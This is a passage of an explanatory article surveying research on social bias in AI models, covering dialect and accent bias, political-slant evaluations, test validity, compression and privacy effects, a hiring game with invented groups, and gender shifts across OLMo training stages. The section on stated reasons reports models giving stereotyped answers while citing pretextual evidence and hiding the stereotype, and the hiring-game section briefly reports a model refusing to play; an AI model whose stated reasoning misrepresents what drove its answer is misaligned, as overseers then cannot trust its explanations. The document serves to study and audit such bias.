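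The association score also predicted the decisions. The odds of a decision against the marginalised group were about 2.7 times as high at a score of 1 as at a score of 0. But the researchers designed the decisions to match the word lists, and for this analysis they put both tasks in one prompt, so GPT-4's first answer could have influenced its second. The link may be weaker in ordinary use. Newer models can reason at length before answering, and *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that this reduces bias on the word test in some cases but not others.

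### Dialect and accent

Researchers call a bias overt if it appears when the prompt names a group, and covert if it appears when only an indirect signal, such as dialect, suggests the group. The best-known evidence of a gap between the two comes from a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Valentin Hofmann, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Dan Jurafsky and Sharese King. They adapted the matched-guise technique, in which listeners hear one speaker use two dialects and judge each recording as if it came from a different person. They gave models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4 texts in African American English or Standard American English and asked them to describe the writer.

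For each adjective, the researchers calculated

log [P(adjective | African American English text) ÷ P(adjective | standard text)]

and averaged it over the texts. If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after one version and 1% after the other, the result is log 2, or about 0.69. The stereotypes that the dialect evoked were more negative than any that experiments had recorded among Americans about African Americans. When prompts mentioned black people explicitly, the associations were much more positive. The models also assigned speakers of the dialect less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, they convicted 69% of these speakers and 62% of speakers of the standard dialect.

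Training on human feedback reduced language models' overt racism but not their dialect bias, according to UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*. In Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*, Kalluri compares the companies' efforts to "whack-a-mole" because the companies had improved mainly on problems critics had already noticed.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models on 2,019 pairs of tweets, each pairing a tweet in African American English with a version that paid workers had rewritten in the standard dialect. The models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. The researchers measured the effect with a form of Cohen's *d*, the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the standard version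 scores 0.3 points higher on average and the standard deviation is 0.5, *d* is 0.6. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

When the models rated tweets one at a time, *d* was between 0.59 and 0.69 in favour of the standard dialect for "articulation", but below 0.2 for "determination". Showing both versions together generally widened the gaps, raising *d* by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. This matters when a model ranks people against one another, as in hiring. However, "articulation" is partly a judgement about style, and a rewritten tweet may be tidier as well as less dialectal, so some of this gap may not reflect a stereotype about the speaker.

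Differences can also cancel out in an average. If a model rates the standard version one point higher in one pair and the dialect version one point higher in another, the average difference is zero. Kondapally and colleagues therefore also average the sizes of the differences, ignoring direction, which gives 1 in this example. But a model that rates tweets erratically gets a high value on this measure even if it favours neither version.

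In side-by-side comparisons, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model showed even more bias when the prompt named each tweet's dialect. Kondapally and colleagues regard this as contrary to Hofmann's result, but Hofmann's overt prompts named a race rather than a dialect. Developers may have trained models to avoid negative remarks about black people but not about dialects.

Research on German fits this explanation. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) finds that every model it tested associated dialect speakers with negative adjectives, and that explicitly labelling people as dialect speakers increased the bias more than showing the model text in dialect. The German broadcaster DW reports that the study covered seven dialects, including Bavarian and Kölsch, and that models described speakers as uneducated or as farm workers.

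Bias against a dialect could reflect its low prestige, its association with a race, or both. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji designed a study to tell these apart, described in Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). They wrote 260 groups of sentences in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Nigerian Standard English helps separate prestige from race because it is a standard variety spoken mostly by black people. Ten open-weight models rated the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, producing more than half a million scores. The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

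Abdullah told Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that covert dialect bias lies in the probabilities a model assigns to words, so ordinary tests of its finished text will not catch it. Probabilities are therefore a sensitive measure, but a small difference in the probability of the word "reliable" may never change a model's decision about a tenant, so tests of decisions are still necessary.

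Accent tests avoid the problem of rewriting because speakers can read the same words. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compares how three speech models answer people with different accents. In 2,880 separate ratings of helpfulness, accent had no significant overall effect. But in direct comparisons, answers to speakers with Eastern European accents won only 31.6% of the time and lost to those for every other accent. The answers were equally respectful in 88% of comparisons, so they differed mainly in the quality of the advice.

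The size of the effect also depends on the task. *VIBE* (2026) finds that accent changed models' answers about four times as much when they gave advice as when they reviewed candidates. This result comes from only 24 speakers, but the models ranked similarly on a second set of recordings (correlation 0.76). *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), by contrast, finds that nine models were fairly robust to demographic factors but highly sensitive to language and to the order of the answer options.

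### Political slant

Most people would agree that changing the name on a CV should make no difference. Political slant is harder to measure because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

OpenAI published a definition of political bias in October 2025. Its evaluation uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model grades each answer for five faults: expressing a political opinion as its own, covering only one side, dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, and refusing without good reason. An answer with none of these faults counts as neutral, so a grader can judge each answer separately.

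Anthropic's evaluation, from November 2025, instead uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposing sides, such as essays for and against a policy. A grader checks whether the model engages with both requests equally well. Here the neutral point is equal treatment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Two equally good but one-sided essays would count as even-handed, although OpenAI's standard could fault both for covering one side. (Anthropic scores refusals and the mention of opposing views separately.)

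Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued in 2025 that complete political neutrality is impossible and that developers can only approximate it. Someone has to decide which topics are political and which positions count as the two sides. Equal treatment is also a doubtful goal when the evidence favours one side, as it does on whether humans are warming the climate. Both companies also use AI models as graders, and these may be politically slanted themselves.

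In a 2025 study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to assess answers from 24 models. Even many Democrats perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning. The study measures what readers perceive, which matters for trust, but an accurate answer can seem slanted to people who are mistaken about the facts.

### Whether the tests measure what they should

In 2020 Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many did not explain what harm "bias" referred to or who was harmed. A year later, Blodgett and other researchers examined four benchmarks made of paired sentences. Many pairs contained no clear stereotype or differed in more than the group mentioned, so it was unclear what the benchmark scores meant.

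A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Taking a Step Back*, van der Wal (2026) treats bias much as psychologists treat intelligence, as something researchers cannot observe directly, and borrows psychologists' ways of checking their tests. A reliable test gives similar results when researchers repeat it or reword the questions. A valid one should also agree with other tests of the same bias.

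Different bias tests often give inconsistent results. In 2025 Kristian Lum and colleagues compared standard benchmarks with realistic tasks in English and found no correlation between the results. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues found a similar gap within individual models in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026). They surveyed 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria about whether men or women usually perform 22 jobs and household tasks. When they asked eight models the same questions, the answers broadly matched the survey, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five general-purpose models.

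The researchers then asked the models, without mentioning gender, to write scripts and other media about a person doing each task. On a scale from −2 (male) to +2 (female), the results shifted towards men by 0.72. The shift was clear in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but much smaller when prompts about the countries outside the United States were in English. The shift is a bias when measured against the survey, but the male share was close to the roughly 75% that researchers have found in film and television, so the models were accurate by that standard. Kazemi and colleagues also cite Western studies in which models' stories over-represent women, which is another reason not to generalise from one task or language.

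*Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found a comparable gap in how models credit quotations. It tested eleven models on quotations from authors of different races and genders, matched for fame by the number of Google results. Even the strongest models identified only about a quarter of the authors in one dataset. All eleven were more accurate for white authors, particularly white men, and less likely to omit their names. For example, GPT-5.1 could name Alice Walker when asked who wrote a quotation, but omitted her when asked to summarise its context. It named another author of similar fame in both cases. Google results are a rough measure of fame, though, and may not match how often each quotation appeared with its author's name in the training data.

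Testing a model also differs from testing a product built on it. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) reviewed existing dialect tests and concluded that auditors could not apply them directly to chatbots. A benchmark score is therefore best seen as a reason to test the product on its actual task.

### Stated reasons as evidence

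Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but an auditor who reads it can still miss a bias that affects the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on BBQ questions to which they had added weak evidence about each of two people. They then swapped the evidence between the two people. A model that relied on the evidence should have changed its answer. The models often gave the stereotyped answer both times, citing different evidence for it and never mentioning the stereotype.

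Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that models' reasoning about job applicants did not mention race or gender, even when their decisions favoured black and female candidates. If a model's reasoning doesn't mention race, that is poor evidence that race had no influence, though a reason that does mention it would be worth investigating. Asking a model to check its own work may not help either, since GPT-4 largely failed to detect the bias when Bai and colleagues asked it to review its biased answers.

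Asking models for reasons can also change the behaviour being tested. In Gerszberg and colleagues' experiment, doing so made models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone, depending on the prompt and the names used, and did not reliably reduce the gender gaps.

### Why the attribute matters

A well-made paired test can establish that an attribute affects the output, but not why. A lower salary for Julia than for Ben could come from pay gaps in the pretraining text, from examples in post-training, or from a tendency to associate the name Julia with more junior roles.

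Pan, Choi and colleagues, in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, rewrote multiple-choice questions in non-standard English and found that language models' accuracy fell by up to 20%. Three grammatical features accounted for most of the loss in several dialects: "y'all", leaving out "is" or "are", and using "it" where standard English has "there". This looks more like trouble with unfamiliar grammar than a stereotype about the speaker. The explanation matters because more training text in the dialect might fix trouble with grammar but would not necessarily remove a stereotype.

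Kondapally and colleagues tried to remove the difference in ratings without first finding its cause. They fine-tuned a Llama model to give each tweet in African American English the same ratings it had given the standard version. This narrowed the difference for about half the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but did not consistently narrow it when the model compared tweets side by side.

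## Experiments that separate the data from the algorithm

In June 2020 PULSE, a program for sharpening photographs of faces, turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. According to VentureBeat, it also gave Samuel L. Jackson blond hair and Asian women white features. A blurred image does not determine the original face, because many sharp faces would look the same when shrunk. PULSE looks for one of these among the faces a neural network can generate. The network had been trained on Flickr photographs of mostly white people.

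Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased." He predicted that the same program, trained on faces from Senegal, would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected the exchange. LeCun answered that he had never called data the only cause, and he listed others, including a model's objective and how people deploy it. But he maintained that data were the main cause in modern systems, because neural networks learn their own features from raw inputs, while older systems relied on features that people designed.

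Several researchers objected that design still matters. El Mahdi El Mhamdi gave the example of a system trained on the whole American population. If it minimised squared error, almost everyone would look white, whereas minimising absolute error might make more people look black. A small calculation confirms that the choice matters, but with the opposite effect. Suppose a program must give a single number for skin tone, and its data contain 70 people at 0 (light) and 30 at 1 (dark). Squared error is smallest at the mean, 0.3. Absolute error is smallest at the median, which is 0 and would still be 0 if the data contained only ten dark-skinned people.

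Experiments can test both sides of this dispute by changing only the data or only the design and measuring the effect on each group. PULSE's developers changed the data by training the system on more diverse faces. *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that its accuracy then ranged from 79% to 90% depending on race. The remaining 11-point gap could reflect the design or an imbalance still present in the new data. Obermeyer and colleagues had changed the design instead in their health study, keeping the same patients and changing what the model predicted.

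### Same data, different design

*Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (Hooker, 2021) makes the best-known case against relying on better data. To correct a dataset, developers have to know in advance which attributes will matter and have complete, reliable labels for them. *Bias in the Machine?*, which summarises the argument, notes that these conditions rarely hold, and that a model can still use proxies when they do. For example, an image collection with equal numbers of men and women may contain very few older men, and nobody will notice if the images have no age labels. Hooker therefore wants developers to consider how their design choices affect people who are rare in the data.

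One such choice is compression, which makes a network small enough to run on a phone. Pruning removes the weights closest to zero, and quantization stores each weight less precisely. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. They used the same images throughout and trained 30 networks at each level of compression to distinguish the effects of compression from chance differences between training runs. Blond women made up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%.

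Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only slightly, from 94.7% to 93.4%, but errors rose unevenly. In the table, a positive is a person whom the network labelled blond. The rates after pruning are calculated from the relative changes in the paper.

| | Before pruning | After removing 95% of weights | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, men | 0.93% | 1.39% | +49.5% |
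| False positive rate, women | 4.12% | 4.38% | +6.3% |
| False negative rate, men | 62.7% | 67.9% | +8.4% |
| False negative rate, women | 19.1% | 26.8% | +40.3% |
| All errors, younger people | 5.17% | 6.24% | +20.6% |
| All errors, older people | 5.73% | 7.78% | +35.8% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise the 49.5% rise in false positives for men and conclude that compression amplifies existing bias. The table does not really support this for men and women. Pruning narrowed the gap between them on both types of error, because the group with the lower rate had the larger rise in each case. The comparison by age is better evidence. The gap in overall errors between older and younger people grew from about 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points, although the data had not changed.

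The first column also supports LeCun. Before any pruning, the network missed 63% of blond men and 19% of blond women, as we would expect if it had learned blond hair mainly from women. This disparity is far larger than any that compression added.

The effect also depends on the method of compression. After quantization to eight bits per weight, the most common prediction among the 30 networks changed for about 400 images, compared with 5,057 after 95% pruning. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of pruning, notes that quantization affects different classes much less than pruning does. Rare attributes were over-represented among the images whose predictions changed. Hooker and colleagues suggest that auditors inspect these images, since finding them requires no labels for sex or age.

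Privacy protection is another design choice that can affect groups unequally. Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person in its data. The usual way to achieve it is to cap how far each example can move the weights at each training step, then add random noise. Suppose 90 examples from a majority each pull a weight in one direction with a force of 1. Another 10 from a minority each pull it the other way with a force of 9, because the model is still badly wrong about them. Without a cap, the forces balance at 90 on each side. With a cap of 1, they become 90 and 10, and the weight moves in the direction that suits the majority.

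In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019), training with differential privacy lowered accuracy much more for under-represented groups. A gender classifier trained this way was much less accurate on black faces than on white ones. PAIR, a research group at Google, describes a medical model in which privacy protection reduced the influence of black patients' data and increased that of white patients' data.

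Later research, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, found that private image models had similar gaps between groups to non-private models with the same overall accuracy. It also argued that the noise in private training distorts such comparisons unless researchers average the model's weights first. If this is right, privacy protection harms small groups mainly by making the whole model less accurate, and a more accurate private model would have a smaller gap.

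Hooker's argument also applies to the length of training. A network can reduce its average error fastest by learning patterns that many examples share, so it may learn about rare groups later. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) trained some of its networks for 100 passes through the CelebA data because long training gave both higher accuracy and lower bias. Stopping early can reduce variance, but it may hurt accuracy more for small groups than for large ones.

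### Bias amplification

Another objection to LeCun was that a model can be more skewed than its data. Jieyu Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 with models that predict several labels at once, including a person's gender, and called it bias amplification. If *T* is the percentage of women in the training images for an occupation and *G* the percentage in the model's output, then

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|.

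Bias here is measured as the distance from an equal split. If women make up 25% of the engineers in the training images but only 10% of those in the output, the training images are 25 percentage points from an equal split and the output is 40 points from it, so amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points. A negative result means that the output is more balanced than the data.

A model trained to match its data can still exaggerate imbalances in them, and one reason is that many systems must give a single best answer. If 75% of engineers in the data are men and a model must guess an engineer's gender from the job alone, always guessing "man" is right 75% of the time. Guessing "man" for a random 75% of engineers would preserve the proportions but be right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). A model that maximises accuracy will therefore label every engineer a man.

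An image generator can produce a different face each time, so it doesn't have to exaggerate in this way. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) tested whether Stable Diffusion does. They chose this model, which makes images from written descriptions, because its training images and captions are public. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They used software to classify the apparent gender of each face in these images and in training images whose captions named the occupation, then compared the two sets.

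Average amplification was 12.57 points, and the 25% and 10% in the example above are the figures for engineers. But the prompts never mentioned gender, while 59.5% of the captions did. Captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. For example, captions specified gender for 68% of the images of female mechanics and 30% of those of male mechanics.

Women made up 40% of engineers where the caption mentioned gender and 10% where it did not, which combined to 25% across all captions. The model's figure was also 10%, for a prompt that did not mention gender. The 15-point gap between the model and the full set of captions therefore disappeared when the model was compared only with captions that resembled its prompt.

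Some of it did for the other occupations. Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions increasingly similar to the prompts, and finally with the captions themselves as prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that do not mention gender | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
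| Similar captions that do not mention gender | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is low partly because many captions specify which gender to draw. Among captions that didn't, amplification was 2.05 points. The remaining amplification also varied with the wording of the prompt. With the closest matching captions, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". Friedrich and colleagues had found amplification in the same model when they chose training images by how well the images themselves, not their captions, matched the prompt.

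Matching the captions changes the explanation of the bias, but someone who asks for a picture of an engineer will still get a man nine times out of ten. If the model had been amplifying the bias in its training data, developers might have looked for the fault in how it generates images. If it is instead reproducing the imbalance in images whose captions omit gender, rewriting the captions could help, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest. However, they can't rule out CLIP, the separate model Stable Diffusion uses to process prompts, as another source of bias, because its training data are not public.

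Researchers can make similar comparisons for language models with public training text, such as OLMo. They face the same problem of deciding which training passages correspond to a prompt.

### Bias about invented groups

A model can also become biased about groups that its training data never mention. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, gave language models a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. (The figures below come from the 2025 version of the paper, which the researchers revised in July 2026.)

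The model acts as a hiring consultant in an imaginary city whose residents belong to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, one candidate from each group applies for a job, and the model chooses one. The model then receives feedback on whether the person was a good fit, and earns a point if so. The 20 jobs fall into four classes based on how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors, for example, are high on both, and janitors are low on both. The model is not told that every candidate has a 90% chance of success in every job.

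Wu and colleagues measured segregation with a stratification index based on entropy, which is higher the more evenly something is spread. If *pⱼ* is the share of a group's hires that are in job class *j*, the group's entropy is

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ.

Entropy is 2 for a group spread evenly over the four classes and 0 for a group confined to one. The index is 2 minus the average entropy of the groups, averaged over repeated games. It is 0 when every group is spread evenly, 1 when each is split equally between two classes, and 2 when each is confined to one. Even random hiring scores above 0, because about ten hires per group are rarely spread evenly.

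| Who made the choices | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before each choice | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |

Newer and larger models segregated more than older and smaller ones from the same family. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku. Models that did better on BBQ, the question benchmark, also tended to segregate more in this game, so a benchmark of familiar stereotypes would not have revealed the problem.

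If the groups' names had associations that the researchers did not expect, each group should have ended up in much the same jobs every game. Wu and colleagues measured how much a group's jobs differed between games, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47, which suggests that most of the patterns formed during play. But Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 0.30 when it answered directly, so some of its very high segregation may have come from the names or from the order in which the prompt listed them.

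Wu and colleagues attribute the segregation to too little exploration. Anyone who chooses repeatedly can exploit an option that has worked or explore others to learn about them. If a model's first doctor is a Tufa, that hire will probably succeed, and the model is then likely to choose a Tufa for similar jobs. It hires few or no doctors from the other groups, so it never learns that they are just as good.

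One test of this explanation lowered every candidate's chance of success to 10%. Early choices then usually failed, which gave the models a reason to try other groups, and segregation fell. Llama 4 Maverick's segregation index was still 1.23 when it answered directly, but only 0.31 when it reasoned first. When the researchers instead gave each job a more realistic success rate, between 6% and 87%, GPT-4o's index was 0.82 without reasoning and 0.60 with it. Models also segregated people strongly when they assigned refugees to cities or conscripts to military camps and no points were awarded, so the effect doesn't depend on points.

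In the original game, the models are judged by their number of successful hires, and segregation does not lower the expected number. Any set of choices is expected to produce 36 successful hires out of 40, so a model that never explores does as well as one that does. The bias appears only when the choices are judged by a symmetry standard, which requires that equally able groups have equal access to each kind of job.

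Wu and colleagues also tried a version in which exploring could improve the results. Each group was best at one class of job, with a 90% success rate, and had rates of 85%, 80% and 75% at the others. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group for a job 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Doubling the number of rounds did not help. This is weaker evidence of poor exploration than it seems, because 40 rounds give an average of only 2.5 observations for each of the 16 combinations of group and job class. That is far too few to tell 90% from 85%, so even a careful explorer would often choose the wrong group.

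Most remedies had limited effects:

- **More randomness.** Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, produced no significant change in three of four models. The fourth, Qwen 2.5 72B, still segregated groups more than people did.
- **Reasoning first.** This usually reduced segregation a little, often not significantly.
- **More information about candidates.** In the refugee version, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average. Adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. Some models continued to rely on ethnicity.
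- **Appeals to fairness.** Asking a model to be fair, or telling it that the city values diversity, sometimes helped. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play when its instructions listed values such as equality.
- **A reward for variety.** This worked best. Nearly all the models then segregated less than random assignment would, though Gemini remained biased.

The reward was a bonus of 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of people from the same group whom the model had already hired for that class of job. Over ten openings in one class, always choosing the same group earns about 2.9 bonus points, while rotating among the four groups earns about 6.7. This remedy worked, so the models could spread jobs evenly when the objective required it. It is less clear that they explored in order to learn, since the bonus directly rewards an even spread. Wu and colleagues also point out that enforcing variety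 can lower the number of successful hires if groups really differ in their success rates, perhaps because of unequal education.

### What remains of the claim about data

LeCun's original sentence is compatible with all these experiments. Biased data often produce biased models, and in two of the cases the data seem to account for most of the disparity. The network trained on CelebA missed most blond men before anyone compressed it, and Stable Diffusion closely followed its captions. But the experiments contradict the stronger claim that a model will be unbiased if its data are. They also contradict the assumption that a bias that came from the data must be removed from the data.

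It is also often impossible to say what share of a bias comes from the data and what share from the design, as an invented example shows. Suppose these are the error rates for a small group:

| | Full network | Pruned network |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | 5% | 6% |
| Skewed data | 10% | 20% |

Skewed data alone adds 5 points and pruning alone adds 1, but together they add 15. When both are present, balancing the data alone would remove 14 of those points, and restoring the full network alone would remove 10. These reductions add up to more than 15 because part of the harm requires both causes. Pruning and privacy protection seem to work like this in practice, since they tend to do the most harm where examples are scarce. This supports LeCun's emphasis on data as a remedy, and Google PAIR itself recommends collecting more data from under-represented groups to offset the harm from privacy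 protection.

The boundary between data and algorithm is blurry. LeCun proposed equalising how often a network sees each category during training. Alex Rubinsteyn, another participant in the 2020 dispute, replied that this is also an algorithmic choice. Amsterdam similarly reweighted its welfare records, which changed how the model learned from them without adding any information.

In the hiring game, the models learned from a biased sample, with many Tufa doctors and few from other groups, but their own choices produced that sample, and every outcome in it was accurate. The groups did not exist until the game began, so earlier data about the Tufa could not have caused the bias, and developers could not have prevented it by balancing what the training text says about each group. The experiment does not rule out earlier data about how people treat groups in general, because the models' readiness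 to generalise about groups may come from pretraining text, where jobs and social groups often go together.

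## Following bias through the stages of training

Researchers need copies of the same model from before and after each stage of training to find out whether a habit such as generalising about groups comes from pretraining or from later training. Most companies release only the finished assistant, if they release the model at all. The Allen Institute for AI, by contrast, had published the full training data and thousands of checkpoints for the model family described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) before OLMo 3.

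If a bias is absent at one checkpoint and present at the next, something in the training between them produced it. Checkpoints can be hard to compare, because a base model continues text while an assistant follows instructions, so a prompt that suits one may not suit the other.

### Gender and occupation in OLMo 7B

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared the institute's first OLMo 7B model with Dolma, its pretraining corpus of about three trillion tokens. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted how often the job title appeared in the same sentence as gendered words such as "she" or "uncle". Words for women outnumbered words for men for only 28 occupations.

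They then collected more than three million responses from the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and an Instruct version further tuned on pairs of better and worse answers. They counted a response only if all its gendered words referred to the same gender. The last column of the table gives the distance between women's share and 50%, averaged over occupations.

| | Women's share compared with Dolma (percentage points) | Average distance from an equal split (percentage points) |
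|---|---|---|
| Dolma | | 25 |
| Base model | −8.5 | 35 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | +10.5 | 21 |
| Instruct | +27.1 | 25 |

The share of women in each occupation in the base model's outputs correlated strongly with the share in the Dolma corpus, whichever prompts and sampling settings the researchers used. But a strong correlation does not mean that the shares are equal. If women's share of three jobs is 10%, 30% and 60% in the corpus and 2%, 22% and 52% in the outputs, the correlation is perfect, even though every output figure is eight points too low.

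Thaler and colleagues describe the base model's 8.5-point drop as bias amplification, but some of the drop may come from how they counted. They searched the corpus sentence by sentence but judged each response as a whole, and discarded responses that mentioned both genders. Suppose six responses mention only men, one mentions only women and three mention both. After the mixed responses are discarded, one of the remaining seven mentions women, although women appear in four of the original ten.

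Instruction tuning reversed the gap. The Instruct model over-represented women in most occupations and was on average as far from an equal split as the Dolma corpus. Compared with Dolma, women's share rose by 52 percentage points in the life and social sciences but by only 10 in construction, so the model's construction workers were still mostly men.

The fine-tuning data do not obviously explain this. In the text used for supervised fine-tuning, 61% of the gendered associations with occupations were male. That is more balanced than Dolma and could have moved the model towards equality, but a model that copied it would still favour men. In the preference data, the accepted answers leaned towards men by 12.8% and the rejected ones by 20.4%. Thaler and colleagues suggest that this difference pushed the model towards women. This could happen even though both sets favoured men, because preference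 tuning trains a model to move away from the rejected answers as well as towards the accepted ones.

The base model and the tuned versions also received different prompts. The base model continued openings such as "On a typical day, the carpenter", while the tuned versions were asked to describe a person who worked as a carpenter. Some of the 19-point rise after supervised fine-tuning may therefore come from the wording. The further rise of almost 17 points in the Instruct model is better evidence that training had an effect, because both tuned versions received the same prompts.

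### Four checkpoints of OLMo 3

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed a newer model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, through one more stage. They tested the base model and the checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Each version wrote short narratives about people in 15 occupations, with or without a university education. The prompts for half of the 19,200 narratives stated the person's gender. In the other half, the model had to choose a gender, and a separate language model labelled the character male, female or neither. Its labels were correct for 90.5% of the narratives with a stated gender.

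When the model had to choose between a male and a female character, the odds of a female character rose at every stage. Odds are the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man, so if 50% of characters are women, the odds are 1. The last two columns below show what the measured ratios would mean for two invented occupations.

| Checkpoint | Odds compared with the base model | 95% confidence interval | Share of women if the base model wrote 10% | Share if it wrote 50% |
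|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | | 10% | 50% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 | 20% | 70% |
| Preference tuning | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 | 24% | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 | 26% | 76% |

All three checkpoints clearly differ from the base model. Their order is less certain, because each ratio compares a checkpoint only with the base model and the intervals overlap widely. Most of the rise had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

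Occupation affected the odds that a person was a woman far more than the stage of training did. Those odds were about eight times as high for secretaries as for artists, and less than a hundredth as high for carpenters as for artists. Post-training made women more common but did not remove the difference between men's jobs and women's jobs, much as in the older model.

The two base models, however, differed. The older one wrote about women less often than its corpus did, while OLMo 3's base model generated a higher share of women than the American workforce has in nearly all of 84 occupations. The prompts may explain part of this, since Gadhia and colleagues told the model to fill in details such as name and gender. The training data differ too. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and written-out reasoning into the last part of OLMo 3's base training, so its base model was already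 trained on some of the material usually associated with post-training.

Gadhia and colleagues also measured how much the content varied within sets of stories with a stated gender. In the base model, stories about women were slightly more varied than stories about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. By the last stage they were about 0.49 standard deviations less varied, because post-training had made the stories about men much more varied and had little effect on those about women. Counting female characters would miss this change and suggest only that post-training favoured women.

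### Why the cause of the shift is unknown

Gadhia and colleagues looked for an explanation of the shift in the main supervised fine-tuning corpus, about 2.1 million requests with answers. It contains 2.41 million words for women, such as "she" and "mother", which is 7.7% more than the 2.24 million for men. They consider this difference too small to account for the shift.

That comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because the surplus is a level, while the odds ratio measures a change. A model that went from writing about women 31% of the time to 52%, the female share of gendered words in the corpus, would more than double its odds of writing about a woman. The mentions of the 15 occupations are stronger evidence against simple copying. Most were male, so a model that copied them should have moved towards men in most of the jobs. But the researchers took these mentions from users' requests,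 whereas supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model to produce the answers.

Several other explanations remain possible:

- The word count leaves out first names. It also gives a word in a mathematics problem the same weight as one in a story, although stories may matter more for how a model invents characters.
- Another corpus lies between the base model and the first fine-tuned checkpoint. Ettinger and colleagues started this fine-tuning from a version of OLMo 3 that they had already trained on examples of long reasoning, and Gadhia and colleagues did not examine those examples.
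- Other models wrote much of the data. GPT-4.1 supplied answers for supervised fine-tuning, and in many preference pairs a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a small one the rejected answer. If GPT-4.1 or the larger Qwen model tends to invent women, OLMo 3 could have learned the tendency from it.
- The base model again received differently worded prompts, which could account for some of the first and largest rise.

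Most of the shift therefore happened between the base model and the end of supervised fine-tuning, but the checkpoints don't show what caused it. To find the cause, researchers could repeat the fine-tuning with one source removed, or with the genders in the stories swapped, and see whether the shift disappears. Estimating the effect of individual examples with influence functions would take less compute.

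### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did repeat the fine-tuning, in a study of cognitive biases. One of these is the framing effect, in which a model prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Their method, called cross-tuning, has five steps:

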